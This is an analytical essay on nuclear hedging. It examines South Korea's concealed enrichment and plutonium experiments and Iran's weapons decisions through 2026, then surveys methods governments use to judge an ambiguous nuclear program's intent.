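The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge or authorization, and that it discovered the laser enrichment only in June 2004. It told inspectors that KAERI's president alone had authorized the laser experiments, which involved about fourteen scientists, and that the researchers had done the plutonium work only out of scientific interest.

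There are reasons to doubt this account. South Korea refused IAEA requests to visit the laser center in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it allowed a visit but no environmental sampling, and still said the laser program used no nuclear material. Inspectors had found traces of plutonium at the Seoul reactor site in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge the plutonium experiment until March 2004. In 1983 it had reported the irradiated uranium to the IAEA as a discarded fuel assembly that had never been irradiated. Its August 2004 declaration also left out some of the work on uranium metal.

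These facts show that people concealed the work, and that the officials who dealt with inspectors either helped them or failed to find out. They do not show that a minister ordered it. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* blames the scientists for suppressing knowledge of the enrichment. The scientists had a motive to hide it, because South Korea had agreed with North Korea in 1991 that neither country would have enrichment or reprocessing facilities, as Arms Control Today notes.

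The timing of the plutonium experiment also makes a presidential order less likely. Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, wanted American support for his dictatorship, and in 1981 he scrapped what remained of the weapons program and cut back KAERI. The scientists separated the plutonium in spring 1982. Even if KAERI's president knew what they were doing, he had no authority to decide for the state whether to pursue weapons.

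In November 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors called South Korea's failure to report the activities a matter of "serious concern". According to the IAEA (2004), the Board also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation and corrective steps. The Board could reach this conclusion without settling why the scientists had done the work, because the breach was the failure to report it.

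### The current debate

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat worsened. Lowther's *Kim's Nukes, Yoon's Qualms* credits him with opening discussion of an independent arsenal. That April the United States and South Korea issued the Washington Declaration and set up the Nuclear Consultative Group. ISDP's *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age* describes both as direct responses to South Korean anxiety about American protection. Yoon's remark looks more like a prediction or a bargaining move than a settled plan, and the kind of reassurance that Park had wanted followed it.

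In early 2025 the US Department of Energy put South Korea on its list of "sensitive" countries. In The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Energy, More Powerful Than White House Officials*, South Korean lawmaker Park Seon-won attributed the listing to security problems at research institutes, including a contractor at an American laboratory who was caught boarding a flight to South Korea with reactor software. He also thought that Yoon's nuclear talk and declaration of martial law had contributed. Without this explanation, an outsider might have taken the listing as a sign that Washington had found secret weapons work.

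That November the two governments published a joint fact sheet in which the United States approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines and supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *The U.S.-South Korea Joint Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the document a roadmap for the alliance. In 1975 American officials had fought for months to stop a single small reprocessing plant. One official told a South Korean visitor that even good inspections would not remove the basic objection to a plutonium facility in the country.

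President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has said that South Korea will not seek nuclear weapons, but polls regularly find that a majority of South Koreans support having them. Lowther attributes this interest largely to fear that the United States will abandon the country. Lind and Press (2025) expect the problem to outlast President Trump, because American voters may elect other leaders who doubt the value of defending allies. *The United States–Republic of Korea Alliance* (CSIS and the Asan Institute, February 2026) proposes the more conventional remedy of stronger American nuclear protection.

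Many South Korean politicians and some former officials now call openly for "nuclear latency". Levite and Dalton report that these advocates explicitly mean the capability to develop nuclear weapons. The advocates are recommending hedging, and a foreign agency can learn of their aim from the newspapers. Lee's government has not adopted their proposal.

An enrichment plant would make the government's purpose harder to judge, since electricity companies and advocates of latency could support it for different reasons. Nuclear submarines might make it harder still, because states can exempt material for permitted military uses from the usual inspections, as Levite and Dalton note. South Korea is probably not a threshold state yet. Burr cites 2016 estimates that it was about eighteen months from a weapon, including roughly six months to produce the fissile material. A working enrichment plant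 could shorten that time even if no South Korean leader had decided to build a bomb.

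## Iran: an option kept open under one leader and reconsidered under the next

Iran ran an organized nuclear weapons program until 2003, when its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, suspended it. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran was keeping open the option to build a bomb. They had still not reported an order to build one when an Israeli strike killed Khamenei on February 28, 2026. His son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, reportedly wants nuclear weapons more than his father did. Iran is harder to judge than Japan or South Korea because it hid its earlier weapons program and reportedly tried to preserve parts of it.

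### The program that stopped in 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed two undisclosed nuclear sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had failed to report nuclear material and the places where it stored and processed that material. In October 2003, as Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013) recounts, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections.

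US intelligence agencies later concluded that secret work on weapons had also stopped that fall. They gave this judgment in a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of assessment they produce together. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, published the main conclusions in *Iran* (2007). The agencies had high confidence that Iranian military bodies had worked "under government direction to develop nuclear weapons" until fall 2003. They thought Iran stopped mainly because its undeclared work had been exposed and pressure had followed.

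If they were right, Iran's leaders may have already made a decision about weapons before 2003. It is unclear from the published conclusions whether they had ordered finished weapons or only the means to make them, as Park apparently did in 1974.

The agencies took years to recognize the halt. In May 2005 they still judged with high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons". Treverton reports that a nearly final draft of the new estimate contained essentially the same view in June 2007, until new intelligence led the agencies to delay it and reconsider. As far as the agencies could tell, the weapons work remained stopped while Iran resumed enrichment in January 2006 and made significant progress installing centrifuges at Natanz in 2007. An analyst who judged Iran's intentions by counting centrifuges would have wrongly concluded that it was speeding up its pursuit of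 a weapon.

The agencies judged with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was "at a minimum" keeping the option of nuclear weapons open, but wrote that "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons". They also could not tell whether Iran would maintain the halt indefinitely "while it weighs its options", or whether it had set deadlines or criteria for restarting. Iran could therefore have been an undecided hedger or could already have had a conditional intention.

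Few people noticed these qualifications. The published conclusions opened with the halt, which President George W. Bush called "eye-popping". A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization and secret uranium work. That definition did not cover the declared enrichment plants, which were the main target of American policy. Treverton thinks the agencies should have opened with a clear warning about what they were leaving out.

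Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, objected that the published version contained none of the evidence, so outsiders could not see why the agencies had changed their judgment. This was a fair complaint. Two of the bodies involved, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, had only moderate confidence that the whole program had stopped. But according to Treverton, later information and new reviews of older information tended to confirm the judgment.

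Senior US officials said for years that Iran did not appear to have decided to build nuclear weapons. In 2010 General Ronald Burgess, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said there was no indication that Iran's government had "made the decision to move ahead". James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in January 2012 that Iran was keeping the option open and that the agencies did not know "if Iran will eventually decide to build nuclear weapons".

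Clapper said in 2012 that the agencies did not know what Iran would decide, which implied that Iran had not yet decided. The 2007 wording, that they did not know what Iran intended, had left open the possibility that Iran had already made a decision and was hiding it.

### Threats, research and a dropped sentence

Before the regional war that began in October 2023, Iranian officials usually played down any interest in nuclear weapons. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst on Iran, describes how this changed, drawing on public statements, press reports and his conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, still said that Iran had achieved deterrence without violating any rules. On April 1 Israel struck Iran's consulate in Syria, and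 on April 13 Iran launched more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. Iranian officials then began to threaten openly that they might build a bomb.

Current and former Iranian officials disagreed about what would make Iran change its nuclear policy. The Revolutionary Guard officer in charge of defending the nuclear sites suggested that even an Israeli threat against those sites might be enough. A former official cited an attack on Iranian soil. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said in May that Iran had "no decision to build a nuclear bomb" but would have to change its military doctrine if its existence were threatened.

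Israel soon went well beyond the first two conditions in these statements. On April 19 it destroyed air-defense equipment protecting a nuclear site. On October 26 it hit missile factories, air defenses and a building that Iran had used for explosives tests in its old weapons program. American and Israeli agencies still assessed that Khamenei had not approved a bomb. The officials had therefore not been describing a settled plan that would take effect once Israel did these things. Brewer thinks some were trying to deter Israel and others were taking part in an uncoordinated argument inside the regime.

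Kharrazi's condition was stricter, and Israel arguably did not meet it until June 2025, when it killed Iran's top military leaders and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called on Iranians to stand up to the regime. By then Israel was also bombing the plants Iran would have needed to build a weapon, so its failure to build one afterward is weaker evidence of whether Kharrazi meant what he said.

Iranian officials made fewer threats as an attack began to look more likely. In October 2024, 39 of the 290 members of parliament called for a revised defense doctrine. But the head of the nuclear program stressed that leaving the NPT would be slow, requiring a new law, Guardian Council approval and a 90-day wait. On November 2, students asked Khamenei whether it was time for Iran to develop nuclear weapons, and he neither endorsed the idea nor ruled it out. Officials may have made fewer threats because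 they feared provoking an attack, or because they had more to hide.

Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian scientists working on computer models, conventional explosives and metallurgy that could be useful for a nuclear bomb. The work continued into the summer. US officials said it could "shrink the knowledge gap" Iran would face if it tried to build a weapon, but they did not consider it part of a renewed weapons program or a sign that Iran had decided to build one.

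By July 2024 the agencies had stopped saying in their regular assessments that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. In a report later that year they instead described activities "that better position it to produce one, if it so chooses", as VOA reported. The new wording caused alarm, but Clapper had used nearly the same phrase in 2012. The dropped sentence was about what scientists were doing, so its removal was no evidence that Khamenei had given them an order.

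In late 2024 or early 2025 Iran reportedly began exploring how to make a crude nuclear device, presumably because it could be built faster than a more advanced one. A leader who had decided to build a bomb might do this, but so might an undecided leader who feared that building one would take too long in an emergency. In January 2025 US agencies assessed that pressure was building on Khamenei to reauthorize the weapons program he had halted in 2003, and that public debate had "emboldened nuclear weapons advocates" among the officials who help make decisions.

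Two months later Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not authorized the suspended program. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025) contrasted this testimony with the 2024 warning about activities that would better position Iran to build a device. The two judgments are compatible because scientists can shorten the path to a bomb even if the leader has not approved building one.

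### The case that Khamenei had already chosen

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack. Beforehand, Israeli officials argued that Iran had advanced toward nuclear weapons. President Trump answered Gabbard's testimony with "She's wrong", according to Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026).

They have a strong argument. Iran had run a secret weapons program before and stopped it under pressure, which doesn't show that its leaders had lost interest. It then built up the material for a bomb and resumed research on parts that a fuel program doesn't need. A leader who wants a bomb and fears an attack has good reason to delay the formal order until everything else is ready, because the order might leak and most of the work can go ahead without it. If Khamenei was only waiting until it was safe to finish, he had already decided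 to build a weapon, and the missing order was a formality. Even if he was undecided, he could have decided to build one in an afternoon, and Israel might have learned of it too late.

The last point is a persuasive reason to fear what Iran could do. Brewer accepts that, for governments facing a state so close to a weapon, ambiguity about its intent could look "like a distinction without a difference". But this argument is about risk and does not show what Khamenei had chosen. The two allies were closer on that question than their leaders' speeches suggested. According to Brewer, both countries' intelligence agencies thought that Iran was closing the technical gaps and that Khamenei had not given the go-ahead. Netanyahu himself, defending the attack, said of an Iranian bomb, "It could be a year. It could be within a few months".

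Critics also call Khamenei's religious ruling, or fatwa, against nuclear weapons a cover story. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, says Iran "falsely sold" a narrow ban on using weapons of mass destruction as a ban on having the bomb. Isfahani is research director of the National Union for Democracy in Iran and wants outside powers to destroy the regime, but others have also questioned the ruling's exact wording and authority.

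The ruling's date also matters, and sources disagree about it. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) places it in the 1990s, which would mean that Iran worked on weapons for years after its leader had forbidden them. Goldberg (2026), in *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*, dates it to the early 2000s and notes that Iran formally cited it at the IAEA in August 2005. If so, Ali Khamenei may have issued the ruling around the time he stopped the program, and it may have justified a choice he was making for other reasons. In April 2025 his adviser Ali Larijani said that Iran might have to set the ruling aside and build a bomb if the United States or Israel attacked it. The ruling was therefore weak evidence that Iran would never build a bomb.

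Khamenei's hesitation was not necessarily fake. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* refers to a "facade of hesitancy" in its summary of a July 2026 New York Times report. But according to a passage of the original report, quoted in *US intel believes Iran's new supreme leader wants nukes* (2026) on the partisan blog The Right Scoop, many US officials believed the hesitancy was "genuine".

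A secret decision to build a bomb would leave different traces from indecision, though few of them would show at an enrichment plant. If Khamenei had given the order, someone would have had to organize the work, with a budget, a chain of command and deadlines, and engineers would have begun turning weapons-grade uranium into metal parts. Without such an order, outsiders would expect to find separate research projects that nobody had authority to combine into a bomb. US officials' description of the 2024 research is closer to the case without an order.

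Officials have little reason to press a leader to restart a program he has already restarted, so the January 2025 judgment that pressure for a bomb was building is evidence that Khamenei had not restarted the program. It is better evidence than a speech if the agencies learned of the pressure from private conversations. Khamenei could have deceived some of the bomb's advocates, but he would have needed people like them to build it. Similarly, a record of him using the ruling in private to turn down his own generals would be strong evidence that he meant it, while his public citations of it prove little.

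Khamenei's successor would also have inherited any secret program, and officials would have had less reason to argue in 2026 about whether to start one. This evidence is weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because the June 2025 attacks targeted scientists as well as plants and might have ended a program that existed in May. On the public evidence, indecision is still the better explanation of Khamenei's conduct up to the attacks, but that judgment depends heavily on intelligence that outsiders cannot inspect.

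### War and succession

The United States and Israel began a larger war on February 28, 2026. Trump said he had acted against an "imminent threat". He later said Iran had been weeks away from a bomb, but Business Recorder reported that most observers disagreed. The strike that killed Ali Khamenei also wounded his son Mojtaba, who became supreme leader in early March.

On March 18 Gabbard (2026) gave the Senate a different account from the president's. She stated in written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the attacks of June 2025. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called Iran an "immediate threat", but ABC News (2026) reported that he cited a series of provocative actions, including a missile buildup. Gabbard said that the agencies were watching for "early indicators" of the position that "the current or any new leadership" would take on authorizing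 a nuclear weapons program. She treated this as a choice Iran's leaders had yet to make and did not assume that the new leader would continue his father's policy.

Sometime before late July, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. Mojtaba Khamenei said afterward that he had consented despite disagreeing "as a matter of principle". Whatever he objected to, he let the state sign, so his personal opinion is an imperfect guide to what Iran will do. The two governments soon accused each other of violating the agreement, and according to Ynet, both had violated it.

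The claim that Mojtaba is far more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was comes mainly from the July 24 New York Times report, which cited unnamed officials briefed on US intelligence. According to the officials, he sees less value in a crude device and would prefer a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. They also said that the agencies had seen no move to restart enrichment or weapons development. Iran had taken steps to protect what it had left, including moving centrifuges to a deeply buried complex called Pickaxe Mountain. A government would take such steps whether it was preserving the option to build a weapon or had already decided to build one.

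News outlets turned the same report into different claims. The headline of Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026) described Mojtaba as "more open" to building a bomb, and The Jerusalem Post's described him as "more interested". Ynet's said he was "pursuing" a nuclear warhead, although its article contained no evidence that anyone had begun to make one. A reader of Ynet's headline would think Iran had a weapons program, but the officials had described what its leader wanted.

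Their evidence about his wishes was also old. Much of it came from public statements and intercepted conversations from before the war, when he had no authority to order a bomb and could favor one without having to deal with the consequences. Since then he had been in hiding and had communicated little even with other Iranian officials, so the agencies had few ways to learn whether power or the war had changed his mind. The public also cannot check the officials' account. The report came out on a day when Trump was meeting senior officials about escalating the war, and the Times pointed out that such a finding could help justify escalation. The finding could still be true, but it is about what he wants and includes no sign that he has ordered a bomb.

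### The argument in Tehran

By the fall of 2026, Iranian officials and clerics were arguing publicly about the country's nuclear doctrine, a subject they had once mostly avoided. In October, Hassan Ghashghavi, the spokesman for parliament's national security commission, reportedly said that support for reconsidering the doctrine was growing. The Levant Files' *Iran's Nuclear Red Line Under Pressure* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified his exact words. In an earlier interview, he said that a future religious ruling could differ from Ali Khamenei's.

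On October 30, Mohammad Javad Haj-Aliakbari, one of Tehran's Friday prayer leaders, called revising the doctrine "a national demand". He asked the authorities to put a proposal to the supreme leader, who would have the final say. On November 22, General Mohammad Jafar Asadi, deputy commander of a central military headquarters, said that religious rulings on making nuclear bombs might change with circumstances, but stressed that he was not qualified to issue such a ruling.

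Isfahani believes the regime has already chosen a policy and is introducing it in stages. His best evidence is that the preacher Haj-Aliakbari heads the council that nominates Friday prayer leaders and scripts their sermons. Isfahani also cites a directive to military commanders, published on the supreme leader's website on October 31, to answer any threat "with no geographical limit". He rejects two other explanations, that Iran is bluffing and that it is creating a concession to trade away in talks.

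The sermon may well have been meant to prepare the public, but it asked officials to send the leader a proposal, which implies that he had not yet approved one. The published account of the directive does not mention nuclear weapons. It also gives no date, place or photograph of the meeting. By Isfahani's own account, no verified image or recording of Mojtaba had appeared since February, so it is uncertain who wrote the directive. In July Trump complained to advisers that it was hard to know who spoke for Iran's top leaders. If the commanders were running the country in Mojtaba's name, as Isfahani thinks they were in March, his private wish for a bomb would matter less than theirs.

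The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, based on another New York Times report, lists President Pezeshkian and the former president Hassan Rouhani among the senior figures who opposed the change and still supported a peaceful doctrine. It also quotes the most direct public statement on whether Iran has decided, made on October 31 by Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council: "No new decision has been made yet." He added that leaders were debating whether to keep the prewar doctrine if war broke out again.

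A government hiding a program might say the same thing, but it would have less reason to admit that it was debating the question, because the admission gives its enemies an argument for attacking first. Rezaei may have meant the remark as a threat, but similar threats in 2024 were not followed by an order to build a weapon. As of late November, Iran had not formally reversed the ruling, and no such order had come to light. Gabbard's statement in March was still the last on the question by a named US official, and later American judgments rest on anonymous officials.

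### The same equipment under a different leader

The US estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon barely changed in this period. Before the June 2025 attacks the estimate was nine months, and afterward it was about a year. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) reported in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* that it was still about a year in May 2026, because the new war had concentrated on Iran's conventional forces. Between those last two estimates, a leader who reportedly wanted a bomb had succeeded the one who suspended Iran's weapons program. This succession was the most important change of the year, and an analyst who tracked only equipment would have missed it.

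In 2003, by contrast, the leader stayed the same but the weapons work stopped, and within three years the enrichment plants were running again. The number of centrifuges was therefore a poor guide to Iran's decision, both when one leader changed his policy and when a new leader took over.

American analysts had long known that their forecasts depended on who was in power. In 1974 they had "no doubt" that Iran would follow other countries in developing nuclear weapons, but only if the Shah was alive in the mid-1980s. The revolution of 1979 overthrew him and he died the next year, so their forecast was never tested. In the 2007 estimate, the agencies assumed that the goals and basic structure of Iran's leadership would stay much as they had been since 1989, and said they could not confidently predict a change or its effects. They also said that even a decision to abandon nuclear weapons would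 be "inherently reversible".

A finding that a state is undecided is partly a finding about particular people. When one of them dies, analysts have to re-estimate the chance that the state will decide to build a weapon, even if inspectors have seen nothing new. Ali Khamenei's long record of restraint is no longer good evidence about what Iran will do. But analysts should not replace "undecided" with "decided", because the evidence of Mojtaba Khamenei's wishes is thin and he has to work with commanders, a president and clerics who disagree.

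### Whether the attacks brought a decision closer

The attacks may have affected both how much Iran's leaders want a bomb and how dangerous it would be to build one. There is more evidence that they increased the desire. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports that in October 2025, four months after the first attacks, Khamenei's adviser Ali Shamkhani said he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defense minister. His statement seems inconsistent with the American judgment that military bodies were already developing weapons in those years, unless he meant that they should have completed the work. The anonymous officials said in July 2026 that Ali Khamenei's killing had intensified Iran's nuclear ambitions. In November Mohammad Ghaderi, a foreign affairs expert in Tehran, told the Times that most people now supported leaving the NPT,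 which had once been a minority position.

Sina Toossi of the Center for International Policy said that advocates of restraint now struggle to explain what Iran gained by staying below the threshold. Mohammad Ali Shabani, an analyst who edits the news site Amwaj.media, said that under Khamenei's policy Iranians "paid for a bomb they didn't have".

Opponents of building a bomb can still argue that Iran would be exposed while it built one. The former diplomat Kourosh Ahmadi warned in the reformist newspaper Shargh that trying to build one would make another attack more likely. American and Israeli intelligence detected even the limited research of 2024, so Iran's leaders have reason to doubt that they could finish a bomb in secret. Fear of this kind has deterred Iran before. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that international pressure had led Iran to halt its weapons program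 in 2003, and inferred that its leaders were weighing disadvantages against benefits.

In 2003 Iran could hope that stopping its weapons work would bring relief. The 2007 estimate suggested that Iran might extend the halt if its leaders saw credible threats together with other ways to gain security, prestige and influence. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026 while, on the best public evidence, Ali Khamenei was still withholding his approval for a bomb. The second attack killed him. The attacks made the threats more credible, but they also made it harder for any Iranian leader to believe that restraint would bring benefits.

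The attacks were only one cause. US agencies had reported growing pressure on Ali Khamenei in January 2025. Israel had struck Iran twice by then, but no one had bombed an enrichment plant. Mojtaba's reported interest in a weapon also largely predated the war, so the war may have mattered more because it put him in charge than because it changed his mind. Supporters of the attacks can reply that Ali Khamenei would eventually have had a successor anyway, perhaps one with an intact enrichment program.

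The attacks probably brought Iran closer to deciding to build a bomb, since they strengthened the Iranians who favor one and removed the leader who had held back from building it. If the estimates are right, the attacks also added about three months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to.

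## Judging a nuclear program without knowing its purpose

Governments have to respond to an ambiguous nuclear program even if they don't know what the state intends, and the state itself may not have decided. Without guessing at a hidden plan, they can hold the state to rules about what it does, check whether its program as a whole fits its stated purpose, watch for an order to build a weapon, or try to influence leaders who have not given that order.

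### Judging acts against rules

A government can judge a nuclear program by what the state has done, without asking why. Acton (2009) points out in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* that the IAEA attaches importance to a state's intentions, although its inspectors do not and cannot assess them. When governments discuss enforcement, they end up arguing about the purpose of ambiguous activities, and nothing can settle the argument. This makes decisive action less likely, which weakens the credibility of the rules.

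In *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009), Acton traces the idea to an American proposal of 1946. Under that plan, an international authority would have run all dangerous nuclear work, and any country that mined uranium or built a reactor on its own would have broken the law. The planners considered it a great advantage that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". An inspector who found a national uranium mine would not have needed to know what the uranium was for.

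This approach suits undecided hedgers because it works even if the state has not decided whether to build weapons. The IAEA's board took a similar approach in 2004, when it criticized South Korea for failing to report nuclear experiments but did not settle why scientists had done them.

The NPT permits much of what the 1946 plan would have banned. A state can enrich uranium, stockpile it and reach the threshold without breaking a rule, so a government that looked only for violations might have nothing to object to until very late. In *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis*, Ford (2010) adds that compliance with the treaty's ban on manufacturing weapons depends partly on purpose. He wants governments to publish the signs from which they infer purpose, as the United States did in 2005. One of those signs was a program that made little sense for energy but much more for weapons, such as heavy-water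 production in a country whose civilian reactors all use ordinary water.

Ford is right about the treaty, but Acton was asking only about states that had already broken their nonproliferation obligations. The American signs would also do little to distinguish a hedger from a bomb-builder, since unneeded heavy water is equally useful to both.

Rules also leave room for dispute. Pierre Goldschmidt, who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, asked in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) how to distinguish non-compliance from a minor reporting oversight, who decides, and why the board never reported South Korea to the UN Security Council. Automatic penalties can make such disputes worse. In the 1990s American law required sanctions for certain missile exports. According to Ford, the Clinton administration learned that containers for Chinese M-11 missiles had reached Pakistan, but held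 that nobody had proved there were missiles inside. Ford served under George W. Bush and is not a neutral source, but President Clinton himself said in 1998 that automatic sanctions put "enormous pressure" on officials to "fudge an evaluation of the facts".

Supporters of a rule-based approach can reply that governments should improve the rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009) records Acton's proposal that governments agree to treat a breach of safeguards as a breach of the NPT. That would make concealment riskier, but it would not affect a state that declares everything.

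Levite and Dalton would place more obligations on a state as it approaches the threshold. A state with a large enrichment or reprocessing program would have to demonstrate a commercial need for it. Enriching uranium above 20 percent or separating plutonium would require special openness, and stocks would have agreed limits. Governments would phase out making and casting uranium or plutonium metal, except for unusual purposes. A standing body under the Security Council could investigate warhead work, which ordinary inspectors cannot.

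Governments could enforce such rules before a state has decided whether to build a weapon. A hedger content to stay two years from a bomb could comply fairly easily, while one that wanted to be three months away would have to stop or break a rule in view of inspectors. But Levite and Dalton concede that states without nuclear weapons are unlikely to accept new limits while the nuclear powers expand their arsenals. They think an outright ban on threshold status is infeasible, and suggest offering easier access to nuclear technology as a reward to states that do without enrichment and reprocessing.

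### Judging the fit of the whole program

A second approach is to compare everything a state does with what a real civilian program looks like. Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) set out five tests for this in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, and Levite and Dalton now apply them to threshold states. The IAEA already uses the first two, correctness and completeness, to assess a state's declarations.

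A hypothetical country has one power reactor, and the foreign builder has promised to supply fuel for the reactor's lifetime. The country builds its own enrichment plant and says the plant is for future reactors.

| Test | What analysts check | The invented program |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether declared material matches what inspectors find | The country declares 3 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 percent, and inspectors' measurements agree |
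| Completeness | Whether the state has declared everything | Inspectors find no other material or sites |
| Compatibility | Whether each activity's scale, timing and economics fit its stated purpose | The one reactor needs none of the uranium, and the country has no plant to turn it into fuel |
| Cohesion | Whether separate activities connect into a known path to a weapon | A mining institute improves detonators, a university models shock waves in metal, and the army tests a missile that can carry 600 kilograms for 1,000 kilometers |
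| Consistency | Whether the program has the usual features of a civilian one | No independent regulator has licensed the plant, and the country has joined no nuclear liability convention |

The program passes the first two tests but fails the compatibility and consistency tests. Dalton and colleagues think legitimate enrichment research needs no more than about 100 grams of uranium, so research does not explain the program's uranium. They also think a national fuel industry has a weak commercial case if it serves fewer than ten power reactors.

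The result on cohesion is less clear. Dalton and colleagues list eight areas of warhead research, including detonators, high explosives, neutron generators and computer models of explosions. A country working in all eight deserves far more scrutiny than a country working in one or two, and the invented country is working in two. Levite (2014) observes that many activities a bomb requires have other possible explanations, including conventional military ones.

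This method is useful because it relies on what is missing from a program. A secret search for a bomb might leave few traces, but anyone can see that a supposed fuel industry makes no fuel. Much of the evidence is public, and analysts can apply the same checklist to friends and rivals. The state can also respond by licensing the plant, joining the convention or opening its accounts.

Dalton and colleagues deliberately tolerate false alarms because they want a bad result to start a conversation, not to be the sole basis for punishment. A government that used the same result to justify an air strike would face just as many false alarms but would no longer have that reason to tolerate them.

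The tests reveal much less about whether anyone has decided to build a weapon. Every entry in the table could be the same whether the invented country's cabinet had ordered a bomb or had only agreed to keep the option. Dalton and colleagues also designed a trial scoring system, but its two scores measure how much of the necessary work a state has done and how well its activities fit their stated purposes, not whether it has made a decision.

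Military preparations might better indicate whether a state has decided to build weapons. They include training troops to store and maintain nuclear weapons, setting up special missile units, and writing nuclear targets and authorization codes into war plans. Dalton and colleagues think such preparations may show a purpose beyond hedging, and found that states have often begun them several years before they had a weapon. But Levite and Dalton list some military capability among the things a threshold state needs, though they expect it to be rudimentary or absent at that stage. Only advanced preparations would therefore be good evidence of a decision.

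### Watching for the decision

As the Iranian case suggested, an order to build would first change how the work is organized. In the invented country, nobody is in charge of all three groups: the mining institute, the university and the missile engineers. After an order, some office would need authority over them and a budget covering their work. Specialists would leave their old jobs and might stop publishing.

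These early changes are ambiguous, and the conclusive one, making bomb components in quantity, comes late. In *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, Eisenstadt (2023) distinguishes leading from lagging indicators of intent. He counts making a bomb as a lagging indicator, because by then other governments may have no time to respond. He would react to a leading indicator, such as the diversion of highly enriched uranium to an uninspected site.

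But a hedger who fears an air strike also has a reason to hide uranium. Suppose that 60 percent of states that have decided to build a bomb would hide uranium, as would 20 percent of undecided hedgers and no states with civilian programs. In the earlier worked example, the chance that the state had decided was 20 percent after typical warning signs. Finding hidden uranium would raise it to 47 percent, while finding bomb components raised it to 75 percent. A government that treated hidden uranium as proof of a decision to build would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

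There may be no order to find. Levite and Dalton warn that leaders may first decide tacitly, to avoid a backlash at home or abroad, and that scientists may do the work before anyone formally decides. Leaders may also mislead their own officials in formal meetings. Levite and Dalton would therefore put more intelligence effort into warheads, missiles, military preparations and the cover stories for them, and would treat reports about leaders' intentions as less reliable. This is sensible for measuring how close a state is to a bomb, but it has agencies rely again on evidence that hedgers and bomb-builders share.

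Agencies can also watch for events that might prompt a decision. These are often public even when the decision is not:

- **An attack.** Leaders may conclude that stopping short of a bomb left them exposed.
- **Doubts about an ally.** Levite and Dalton see renewed interest in nuclear options among American allies. In June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law, and Poland's president has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential". Neither is a weapons decision.
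- **A new leader.** In 2023 Eisenstadt warned that the succession to Ali Khamenei could be a turning point, because the hardliners he had promoted might not want to keep hedging.
- **Technical success.** Once a program nears the threshold, officials and engineers may press to finish it. Levite and Dalton think this may help explain India's nuclear tests in 1998.

An event such as a neighbor's nuclear test or an ally's troop withdrawal is a reason to redo the estimate, but it does not show what the new estimate should be. China's first nuclear test led Japan only to commission studies, while the withdrawal of American troops helped push South Korea's Park Chung-hee into secret work on warheads.

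### Changing the decision

If leaders have not decided, other governments' actions will influence their decision. Eisenstadt bases his policy on this and describes its aim as "keep the hedger hedging". He criticizes the assumption that Iran is fixated on the bomb because it limits policy to sabotage and threats. He would also try to persuade Iran's leaders that a bomb would damage other things they want. A bomb could isolate the country, start a regional arms race and itself be vulnerable to sabotage.

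Assurances, pressure and threats can all encourage restraint or backfire. A security guarantee removes a reason to build a weapon, but if it is generous, other states may conclude that approaching the threshold brings rewards. Sanctions make a program more costly, but once a country has suffered them for years, advocates of the bomb can argue that it has already borne the punishment and might as well have the weapon.

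Threats are hard to keep credible. In 2012 Prime Minister Netanyahu publicly drew a red line at 20 percent enrichment. Iran went well past it, but Levite and Dalton note that Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants until mid-2025. Eisenstadt proposed three red lines in 2023, and Iran had already crossed the first by stockpiling highly enriched uranium. A threat also needs an assurance, since leaders who expect to be attacked even if they stop have little reason to stop.

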